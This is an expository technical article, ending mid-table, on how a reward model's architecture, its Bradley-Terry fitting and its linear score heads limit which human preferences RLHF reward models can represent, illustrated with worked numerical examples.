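# How a reward model's architecture limits the preferences and goals it can express

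## What a reward model is and which choices fix its form

A reward model is a learned function that scores an answer or a course of behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, then train a second system, the policy, to get high scores from it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls RLHF the standard training recipe for frontier language models.

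A reward model's form consists of the inputs, computation and outputs that its designers choose before they collect any human judgements. Because of these choices, the model can't express some preferences, whatever data it is trained on, and can express others but has difficulty learning them.

### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning needs a number that measures how well the system did. Video games have a score, but most things people want from a machine do not come with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg or clean a table. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

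These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so it is impractical for a person to score every attempt. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a function to them, and used it to score the agent's behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score. The judgements covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of judging was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

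### One comparison, from the labeller to the policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

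The example used here comes from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The prompt, x, is a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. Answer A is one sentence about generating energy through respiration. Answer B is long and confident but wrong, because it describes the making of proteins. People prefer A. An open reward model called RM-Mistral-7B scores A at 1.23 and B at −0.92.

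To connect scores with choices, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′ it sets

P(y preferred to y′) = F(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where F(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here the gap is 2.15 and F(2.15) is about 0.90, so the model predicts that nine people in ten would pick A. The gap between two scores is the log odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between one answer's probability of winning and the other's. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win.

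Training adjusts the parameters of r so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, the loss for one comparison is

−log F(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. For the mitochondria pair the loss is about 0.11. Had the labeller picked B, it would have been about 2.26. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the losing answer, 0.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so a surprising choice moves the parameters far more than an expected one.

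The fitted reward model then takes the labeller's place. The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets one score for it. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and that the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)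 still gives the same objective, and explains that without the penalty a policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

### The body and the score head

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and arrives at a vector of numbers. A final layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model by taking the fine-tuned language model, removing this final layer and having the network output a single number instead. The result has two parts, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes it as

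r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)).

φ is the body of the network. The tokens of the prompt followed by those of the answer go in, and one vector comes out, the representation, which developers usually read off at the last token. g is the score head. The vector goes in and one number comes out, nearly always by a weighted sum: g(h) = w · h + b. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two open reward models that Nadaf took apart, the body has 32 layers and the vector has 4,096 entries. The head of this eight-billion-parameter model therefore amounts to 4,096 weights and at most one constant.

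Almost all the computation happens in φ, but the head receives only the vector φ outputs, so no head can score two answers differently if φ gives them the same vector. A linear head also scores answers only by their vectors' position along the direction of w, and ignores any difference at right angles to it.

A reward model can be smaller than the policy it trains. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion, both to save computation and because training a reward model of the largest size could be unstable.

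### The choices that fix the form

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts reward models by their base architecture, by the format of the reward, by whether they score answers singly or in pairs, and by whether they grade a whole answer or its steps. A somewhat different list is more useful for working out which preferences a model can express.

- Which inputs reach the function. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues the reward depended on the current observation and action; in the Atari games it depended on the preceding four observations. For a language model the usual input is the prompt and the answer. Who is asking, or what the user later did with the advice, makes no difference to the score unless someone puts it into the text.
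- Which features it computes. Earlier work on learning from comparisons could assume a reward that was linear in a few hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks, which form their own features during training.
- One number or several. ArmoRM, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes it, predicts 19 separate objectives, among them helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gating network then weights them according to the prompt and adds them into one score.
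- How scores become choice probabilities. The logistic function is the default. Christiano and colleagues mixed in a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, since people slip even when the difference is glaring; under that rule no predicted probability can exceed 0.95. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a variant from Llama 2 that requires a larger gap where labellers had reported a stronger preference. The Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.
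- How scores add over time. Christiano and colleagues summed the reward of every step in a clip without discounting, which amounts to assuming that the viewer does not care when in the clip a good thing happens. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives one reward for an entire summary. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning.
- One function for all people, or many. Ouyang and colleagues pooled the judgements of about 40 contractors, any two of whom agreed about 73% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews a line of work which holds that a single score may be too limited when users disagree, and which has led to mixtures of rewards that vary with the context.
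- A separate head, or the policy's own probabilities. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, developers train the policy on the comparisons directly, and its log probabilities serve as an implicit reward.
- A bare score, or a written judgement. *RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into discriminative ones, which map a vector to a number as above, and generative ones, in which a language model produces its preference as text. Wu adds a hybrid with two heads, one for the number and one for the critique.

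The reward model that Lambert treats as the default takes a prompt and an answer as input, extracts features with a pretrained language model, and applies a linear head at the last token to produce a single score. It uses the logistic function to relate these scores to preferences. Most open reward models in use share this design.

### An ordering with gaps

Adding 5 to both mitochondria scores raises them to 6.23 and 4.08, but the gap is still 2.15 and the predicted probability is still 0.90. The loss depends only on gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant, which may differ from one prompt to the next. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices. They also lead to the same best policy under the penalised objective,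 because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Developers fix the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did the same with its reference summaries. This gives scores a reference point on average, but the comparisons still give no grounds for saying that an answer about mitochondria with a score of 1.23 is better than a poem with a score of 0.4, because no labeller compared the two. The difference between those scores depends on the weights that all prompts share and on how training happened to go.

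The gaps between scores, by contrast, carry information. Doubling both scores leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the predicted share of people choosing A from 90% to nearly 99%. It also changes the best policy under the penalised objective, which multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β). When β is 1, that factor is about 9 for the original gap and about 74 for the doubled one.

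The order of a reward model's scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order, but if labellers err more often the closer two answers are in value, the error rate reveals how close they are. The result assumes unlimited data and noise that exactly follows the Bradley-Terry model, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to meet such assumptions perfectly. If contractors disagree because they are tired or want different things, the fitted gaps will reflect that as well.

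### Function class and representable preferences

The function class of an architecture is the set of all functions it can compute as its parameters vary. A preference is representable if some function in the class reproduces it exactly. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, this means that for any prompt and any two answers, the log odds of a human choosing the first answer over the second must equal the first answer's score minus the second's. A weaker requirement is that the scores put the answers in the right order.

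For example, suppose the body outputs only n, the number of words in the answer, and the head is linear, so that r = wn + b. The constant b cancels when two answers are compared, so the sign of w determines the ordering: longer is better, shorter is better, or length does not matter. No function in this class can represent the preference of a reader who likes answers of about 200 words and likes them less the further they are from that length in either direction. Training will choose the best function in the class, and the error that remains (the approximation error) does not shrink with more data. If the body also outputs n², the head can compute 400n − n², which peaks at n = 200 and ranks answers by their closeness to 200 words, as the reader does.

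Real reward models learn thousands of features from the data, so they can express far more functions than the toy model. Even a very large network cannot represent every preference, though, because enlarging the body expands only the second item on the list above. The model still gives each answer a single score, its prediction still depends on the difference between two scores, and the same function still has to represent everyone whose judgements went into the dataset.

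## The bias of a too narrow function class, in curve fitting and in reward fitting

A straight line can't follow a bend in the data, however many points there are. Similarly, a reward that is linear in word count can't represent the preferences of a reader who likes a length of 200 words best. Statisticians worked out decades ago how a fit behaves when the function class is too narrow, and most of their analysis also applies to rewards.

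### Approximation error and estimation error

A fitting procedure takes a class of functions and returns the member with the smallest average error on a sample. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, splits the shortfall of the resulting function f̂ into two parts:

L(f̂) − L(f₀) = [L(f̂) − L(f*)] + [L(f*) − L(f₀)].

L is the average error on fresh data, f* is the best function in the class, and f₀ is the best predictor of any form. The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample may lead us to choose the wrong member of the class. The second is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the class. More data shrinks the estimation error. For large samples, four times as much data should roughly halve it, according to *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2023). The approximation error doesn't depend on the sample, so more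 data doesn't change it.

Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error but usually increases the estimation error. Sutherland fits polynomials to a small noisy sample from a cubic curve. A straight line has a mean squared error of 1.22 on test data, and a cubic has 0.34. A polynomial of degree 14 fits the training points almost perfectly, but its test error is about 778,000. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in rewards fitted to simulated comparisons. As the networks grew deeper and wider, the regret (the true reward lost by acting on the fitted one) fell and then rose, though a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum.

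Statisticians also use "bias" to mean the gap between the truth and the average of the fits that many training sets would produce, which is slightly different from approximation error. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) shows that the two can differ. For example, the average of two one-step functions can have two steps, so it lies outside the class of one-step functions and may fit better than any function in it. In one of the paper's simulations with decision trees, the bias fell to zero while the approximation error did not. The two are equal for ordinary least-squares lines.

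### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Let y = x², with no noise, and let x be uniform on [0, 1]. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The covariance is E[x³] − E[x]E[x²] = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), which makes it

y = x − 1/6.

The best-fitting line is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle, and its mean squared error is 1/180. A line fitted to a thousand points will be close to this one, and a line fitted to a billion will be closer, but more data cannot reduce the error below that value.

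If x is uniform on [0, 2] instead, the best line is 2x − 2/3. Only the range of x has changed, but at x = 1, where the true value is 1, the first line gives 5/6 and the second gives 4/3. Fitting a parabola would recover x² from either range.

Both lines slope upwards, so for positive x they rank any two points in the same order as x² does. But they get the size of the differences wrong. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1, x² rises by 0.01, while the first line rises by 0.1. Lines fitted on other ranges can also get the ranking wrong. The best line on [−1, 1] is flat, at 1/3, so it gives every point the same value. The best line on [−2, 1] is 1/2 − x, which ranks x = 0 above x = 1 even though 0² is less than 1².

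### The limit of a misspecified maximum likelihood fit

Reward models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. To describe where such a fit ends up, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that appears in the penalty on the policy. For a true distribution g and a model f,

KL(g ‖ f) = E[log(g(z) / f(z))], with z drawn from g.

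It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping g and f generally changes its value. For a choice between two answers, where the true share choosing the first is p and the model predicts q, it becomes

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the main argument. As the sample grows, the average log likelihood of a model f approaches E[log f(z)], which equals E[log g(z)] − KL(g ‖ f), where g is the true density. The first term is the same for every model in the class, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence, and the fit converges to the member of the class with the smallest divergence from g. The result needs a unique closest member and some technical conditions. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of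 Misspecified Models*, brought the theory into a single framework and credited Berk and Huber with the first independent work on whether such fits converge.

The least-squares line is a special case of minimizing KL divergence. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence is proportional to the squared difference between their means, so the line with the smallest squared error also has the smallest KL divergence. The divergence is an average over data drawn from g, so the best line changed when the range of x changed.

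The closest member of a class can be less useful than another member. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this for a choice between two actions, each of which produces one reward bit and several irrelevant bits. The class is so narrow that its members must give all of an action's bits the same probability of being 1. Suppose the reward bit has probability 0.8 under the first action and 0.3 under the second, while each of four irrelevant bits has probabilities 0.1 and 0.6. Fitting all five bits gives the averages, 0.24 and 0.54, so the second action looks better. Fitting the same class to the reward bit alone gives the correct reward probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3.

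### Which pairs people compared

In reward fitting, the data are choices between pairs of answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair. Each divergence is between the share of people who choose an answer and the share the model predicts, and its weight is how often the pair appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the same kind of weighting for DPO.

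The example of the reader who likes 200-word answers shows the effect of the weights. If n is the length in hundreds of words and the true reward is 4n − n², answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are worth 3, 4 and 3. The 200-word answer wins 73% of the time against either of the others. The reward model can only represent rewards of the form r = wn.

If labellers see only answers of 100 and 200 words, the best w is 1, and the model scores longer answers higher. If they see only answers of 200 and 300 words, the best w is −1. If three-quarters of the comparisons are of the first kind and one quarter are of the second, the longer answer wins 0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 27%, or about 62% of the time, and the best w is 0.47. The model then predicts that 62% of people will choose the longer answer in every comparison. This is too low for the first kind of pair and reverses the order for the second, where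 only 27% prefer the longer answer. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions leaves w at 0.47.

Pukdee and colleagues also varied the data while keeping a real model's form fixed. They trained four linear score heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. Accuracy on a common test set ranged from 74% to 82%. The head trained on pairs from the same source as the test set did best, and the two trained on mainly safety-related comparisons did worst. The choice of comparisons thus made a sizeable difference to what the same architecture learned. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow class, because the datasets also differ in their labellers and prompts, and 10,000 pairs leave some estimation error. In addition, the test labels came from another reward model.

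An error in a fitted reward matters only if it changes the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Pukdee and colleagues point out that an error in the gap can't reverse the order of the answers if it is smaller than the true gap. Answers that people value almost equally are therefore the easiest to put in the wrong order. In the word-count example, the true gap is 1 for both kinds of pair. The fitted gap is off by 0.53 for the first kind, which stays in the right order, and by 1.47 for the second, which is reversed.

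Even when the order stays the same, the gaps can vary enormously with how developers build the pairs. One common method is to sample N answers and pair the best with another from the batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses simplified versions of this, in which the rejected answer comes from a separate draw and is either an ordinary answer or the worst of N. The fitted reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected ones.

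Suppose N = 4, there are many possible answers, and one answer beats a share q of them. Up to a constant, its reward is 3 log q when the rejected answers are ordinary and 3 log(q/(1 − q)) when they are the worst of four. Both formulas rank the answers by q, but going from the 90th percentile to the 99th adds 0.29 to the reward in the first case and 7.2 in the second. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy would multiply the starting odds of the 99th-percentile answer over the 90th-percentile one by 1.33 under the first reward and by 1,331 under the second.

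### Hard and soft limits

No value of w lets the word-count model describe the reader. Adding n² to its features makes an accurate description possible, but training may still produce weights that don't give one.

Suppose labellers compare only answers of 100 and 200 words, and the reward is modelled as an + bn², where n is the length in hundreds of words. The comparisons then determine only that a + 3b = 1. The true values, a = 4 and b = −1, meet this condition, but so do infinitely many others. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 if it starts from zero. The resulting reward fits the comparisons exactly, but it keeps rising with length and predicts that 83% of people will prefer 300 words to 200, when the true figure is 27%.

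This is a soft limit, because some setting of the weights expresses the preference but training doesn't find it. Comparisons of 200 words with 300 words would add the condition a + 5b = −1 and leave only the true values. They would not have enabled the model with a single weight to express the preference. Sutherland gives a similar example in which a dataset records people's heights in both metres and inches. Many weightings of the two columns predict equally well on such data, but their predictions can differ widely on data where the columns aren't proportional.

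Soft limits can also arise because the sample is too small (estimation error) or because the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the sample. Brown and Ali treat the second cause as a separate term, the optimisation error. Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, draws a related distinction between misspecification and misgeneralisation, and adds ambiguous preferences as a third kind of failure.

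It can be hard to tell whether a reward model's mistake comes from its function class or its training data. A model that favours long answers might be unable to represent a preference for the right length, or its training data might have lacked the comparisons that would have taught it that preference. The first problem requires a different function class, while different data may be enough to fix the second.

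### What universal approximation covers

Real reward models are neural networks, and universal approximation theorems might seem to remove the hard limit for them. In the usual version, a network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that the true reward is g(Ψ(x, y)), where Ψ is a known embedding (a vector of features of the prompt x and answer y) and g is an unknown function. Reward modelling then reduces to learning g, which a large enough network can approximate. A network with Ψ = n as its only input could fit the 200-word reader's preferences.

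A network that receives only Ψ would poorly fit the preferences of a reader who cares whether the answer is true, because a true answer and a false one of the same length have the same Ψ. Giving the network the full text removes that obstacle, but it must still give each answer the same score for a doctor and a frightened patient who send the same text and want different answers. Widening its layers doesn't fix this, because it only adds more functions of the same input.

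A larger network doesn't change how its output is used either. Each answer still gets a single score, and where rewards add up over time, the total is still a sum. Suppose someone wants exactly one reminder about an appointment, but the reward model scores each reminder without reference to earlier ones. Two identical reminders then earn twice as much as one, so if one scores higher than none, two score higher still, whatever network computes the reward.

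The theorems also guarantee only that suitable weights exist in some sufficiently large network. The developers' network may not be large enough, and even if it is, training may not find those weights. So soft limits remain even when the architecture imposes no hard limit.

### Where rewards differ from curves

In curve fitting, a target function always exists, because the average y at each x is itself a function of x, whatever its shape. In reward fitting, a target reward function may not exist, because it would have to reproduce the preference probability for every pair of answers using only one score per answer.

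According to Pukdee and colleagues, scores can do this only if the odds in favour of y over y′ equal h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and if 73% also prefer B to C, the odds of A over C must be about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Suppose that in fact 73% prefer A to C as well. There is nothing especially odd about such people, but no set of scores reproduces their choices. (In a preference cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, scores can't even get the order right.)

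If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best scores are about 0.69 apart. The model then predicts 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C. If nobody compares A with C, the best scores are 1 apart and the prediction for that pair is 88%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the preferences, the best fit depends on the distribution the compared answers come from. The fit still matches each answer's average win rate against answers from that distribution. With equal comparisons, A wins 73% of the time on average in both the data and the model, because the error against B offsets the error against C.

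Pukdee and colleagues simulated this kind of misspecification with 16 items and a small neural network. They distorted the choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 without the distortion. More comparisons brought the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but even those could not reproduce the distorted probabilities.

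The remaining errors can change a conclusion about whole groups of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups. The true log odds in comparisons between the groups favor the first group, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives that group the lower average score. This example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

Developers have some control over whether the Bradley-Terry model holds, because they choose how to generate the pairs. It holds automatically if the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, as when one generator writes good answers and another writes bad ones. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Even when the model holds, it describes only the pairs as generated, so a reward model can fit them perfectly and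 still capture the difference between two generators instead of what people want.

Fitted rewards are also used differently from fitted curves. People often use a fitted line to make predictions within the range of the data, where the average error is a fair guide to its accuracy. Developers train policies to maximise a fitted reward, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that this amplifies misspecification. The word-count model with w = 0.47 gets the order wrong in a quarter of its comparisons, but a policy trained to maximise its score would learn to write answers far longer than any the labellers saw.

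## Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features

The word-count reward has one feature and one weight. Adding more features gives the general linear reward,

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d,

where the designers choose the d features in advance and training sets only the weights. A language reward model is linear in this sense if its developers freeze the body and train only the score head.

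### Known features, unknown weights

Linear rewards have long been used in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already acts well. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used a table with one reward per state when the number of states was small, and a weighted sum of feature functions when it was large or infinite. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the move from a table to a weighted sum for beginners.

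*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but didn't believe they could write down how much weight each of these features should get. They therefore assumed that the features were known but the weights were not.

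If a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a policy's total reward is w · μ, where w is the vector of weights and μ lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates over time. Two policies with the same μ earn the same reward for any w, so an algorithm can learn to match an expert without finding the true weights. One such algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. The resulting mixture of policies comes close to the expert's performance under any weights of limited size.

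This guarantee depends on having the right features. If the true reward also contains a remainder that the features don't capture, Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the remainder's largest value. They call this graceful degradation, but the constant of proportionality can be large. In their gridworld experiments, each step counted 99% as much as the one before, so the remainder can total as much as 100 times its largest value, and two policies with identical feature totals can differ in total reward by up to 200 times that value. If no feature records ambulances, a car could match the expert on lane, speed and distance but never give way to an ambulance.

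### The rankings a weight vector can produce

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example of rankings that a linear reward can't express. The reward uses a single feature, which has values 0, 1 and 2 for three answers. A positive weight ranks the answers from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order. No weight produces the other four possible rankings, all of which put the middle answer first or last.

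More features allow more rankings. With d features, every ranking of up to d + 1 answers can be produced by some weight vector, provided that the answers are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With more answers than that, the share of rankings that weight vectors can produce falls quickly. With two features, as the weight vector turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when the vector is at right angles to the difference between two answers, which happens twice per pair. Four answers have six pairs, so at most 12 of their 24 rankings are possible. Ten answers have 45 pairs, so at most 90 of their 3,628,800 rankings are possible.

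A score head with 4,096 weights can put up to 4,097 answers to one prompt in any order, provided the answers' vectors are in general position. But the head uses the same weights for every prompt. The scores of four answers have three independent gaps between them, so the head can match any combination of rankings for at most 1,365 such prompts. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. With that many, the head can match people's rankings only if their preferences follow directions that already exist in the representation. Developers usually train the body along with the head, which lets those directions change.

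### Detecting a missing feature

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to carry cups close to the table, but its reward has no feature for height above the table. The owner pushes the arm down. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show a flaw in the usual learning methods. Even those that assign a probability to every possible set of weights treat the push as evidence about which of the available rewards is correct, without testing whether any of them is. If the push also moves the cup nearer to a laptop, and distance to the laptop is a feature, the robot may infer that its owner wants cups near laptops.

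Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses a standard model of imperfect human choice. The probability of an input u under the hypothesis θ is proportional to

e^(−β C_θ(u)),

where C_θ is the cost that the hypothesis assigns to the resulting motion and effort. If β is 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to acting perfectly. Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with θ and called the estimate the robot's situational confidence. When some available reward explains the person's inputs, they look sensible and the estimated β is high. When none does, the inputs look like mistakes under every hypothesis, and only a low β can account for them.

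For example, suppose pushing the robot's arm takes the owner one unit of effort and improves nothing that the robot's features measure. The odds of pushing rather than leaving the arm alone are e^(−β). If the owner pushes at every opportunity, the best-fitting β is 0, which means the pushes carry no information about θ. This is a reason to leave the robot's weights unchanged and to suspect that it lacks a feature.

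The Bradley-Terry model has no separate β, because multiplying every gap by β is equivalent to multiplying w by β. In the word-count example, adding comparisons that favoured a weight of the opposite sign reduced the best weight from 1 to 0.47, which makes the labellers look noisier than they were. A developer therefore can't tell from small score gaps alone whether the labellers were careless or cared about a feature the model lacks.

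Bobu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. Sometimes a person wants something that no reward in the robot's class can express, but one of those rewards still explains the current input fairly well, so the method treats the effect of the missing feature as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with more expressive classes, which can explain each input more easily. Detecting the problem would require much more input. They tested the method with demonstrations and physical corrections on a seven-joint robot arm, but only for motion planning with a few features.

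Once a robot has detected that its reward is missing a feature, a person can teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people guide the arm from positions where the missing feature was strong to positions where it was weak, for example from high above the table down to its surface. The robot learned the feature from these traces and added it to the reward. This took less data than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations with a deep network, and the resulting reward generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) combines detection with teaching by having the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature when the estimated β falls below a threshold.

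A reward can also include a feature whose weight the data don't adequately determine, which is the soft limit discussed earlier. People giving demonstrations may neglect a feature because it is physically hard to show or because they are attending to something else. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for such features, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

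### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

Linear rewards can go wrong even when no feature is missing. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each person ranks answers by their own linear reward, and that these rewards share the same features and differ only in their weights. A developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one linear reward to them.

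Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward can violate two requirements from voting theory, for a broad family of convex losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some weight vector produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward produces that ranking too. The violations can occur even with complete rankings from every person and an exact optimum, so they don't depend on sampling error or poor optimisation.

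A version of their construction with two features and three answers shows how this happens. The answers are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two-thirds of people have weights (1, 1) and rank the answers a, b, c. The other third have weights (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a. Every pair therefore splits two to one, and the scores that best fit these splits are evenly spaced, about 0.47 apart. The first feature is also evenly spaced across the three answers, so the best weights are (0.47, 0). The second feature gets no weight, although two-thirds of people value it and the rest are indifferent to it.

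Each answer now gets a close copy. The copies of a and b have 0.02 less of the first feature. The copy of c, c′, has 0.02 less of the first feature and 0.04 more of the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c. For the majority, the gain in the second feature outweighs the loss in the first, while the minority wants less of the first feature. Fitting all six answers gives weights of about (0.44, 0.05), so c′ scores 0.007 below c. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect parameter value in the published proof, but say that it can be corrected and that the theorem stands.

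The reversal is tiny in this example. The model predicts that 49.8% of people will prefer c′, when in fact everyone does. With a KL penalty of weight 1, a reward gap of 0.007 would change the policy's odds between the two answers by less than 1%. The theorem shows that the order can be wrong, but this example gives the policy only a small incentive to write the worse answer.

The reversal happens because the reward model scores every answer with the same weights. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the Bradley-Terry fit preserves unanimous preferences when each answer has its own score, independent of its features. Separate scores aren't practical for language models, because the reward model must also score answers nobody has compared.

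Ge and colleagues considered a loss that penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair instead of disagreement with each person. This loss restores majority consistency, but they proved that any linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can still reverse a unanimous preference. They then designed a rule that meets both requirements. It first discards every ranking that violates a unanimous preference or that no weight vector can produce. Among the answers that can still come first, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule relies on each person's own ranking being linear, since otherwise there may be no ranking left to choose.

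### A finite budget of weight

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain these reversals using an example with only one voter. In their main application, the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each used to compare answers. A unanimous reversal then means that one answer is more helpful and less toxic than another but gets a lower score.

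Suppose the voter has weights (0.5, 1) and the answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and therefore ranks them a, c, b. Suppose also that the fitted weight vector must have length 1. The table compares the best such vector with the voter's own weights, scaled down to the same length.

| | Voter's direction (0.447, 0.894) | Best fit (0.998, 0.055) |
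|---|---|---|
| Score of a | 0.447 | 0.998 |
| Score of b | 0 | 0 |
| Score of c | 0.045 | −0.094 |
| Loss on the two comparisons with a | 1.01 | 0.60 |
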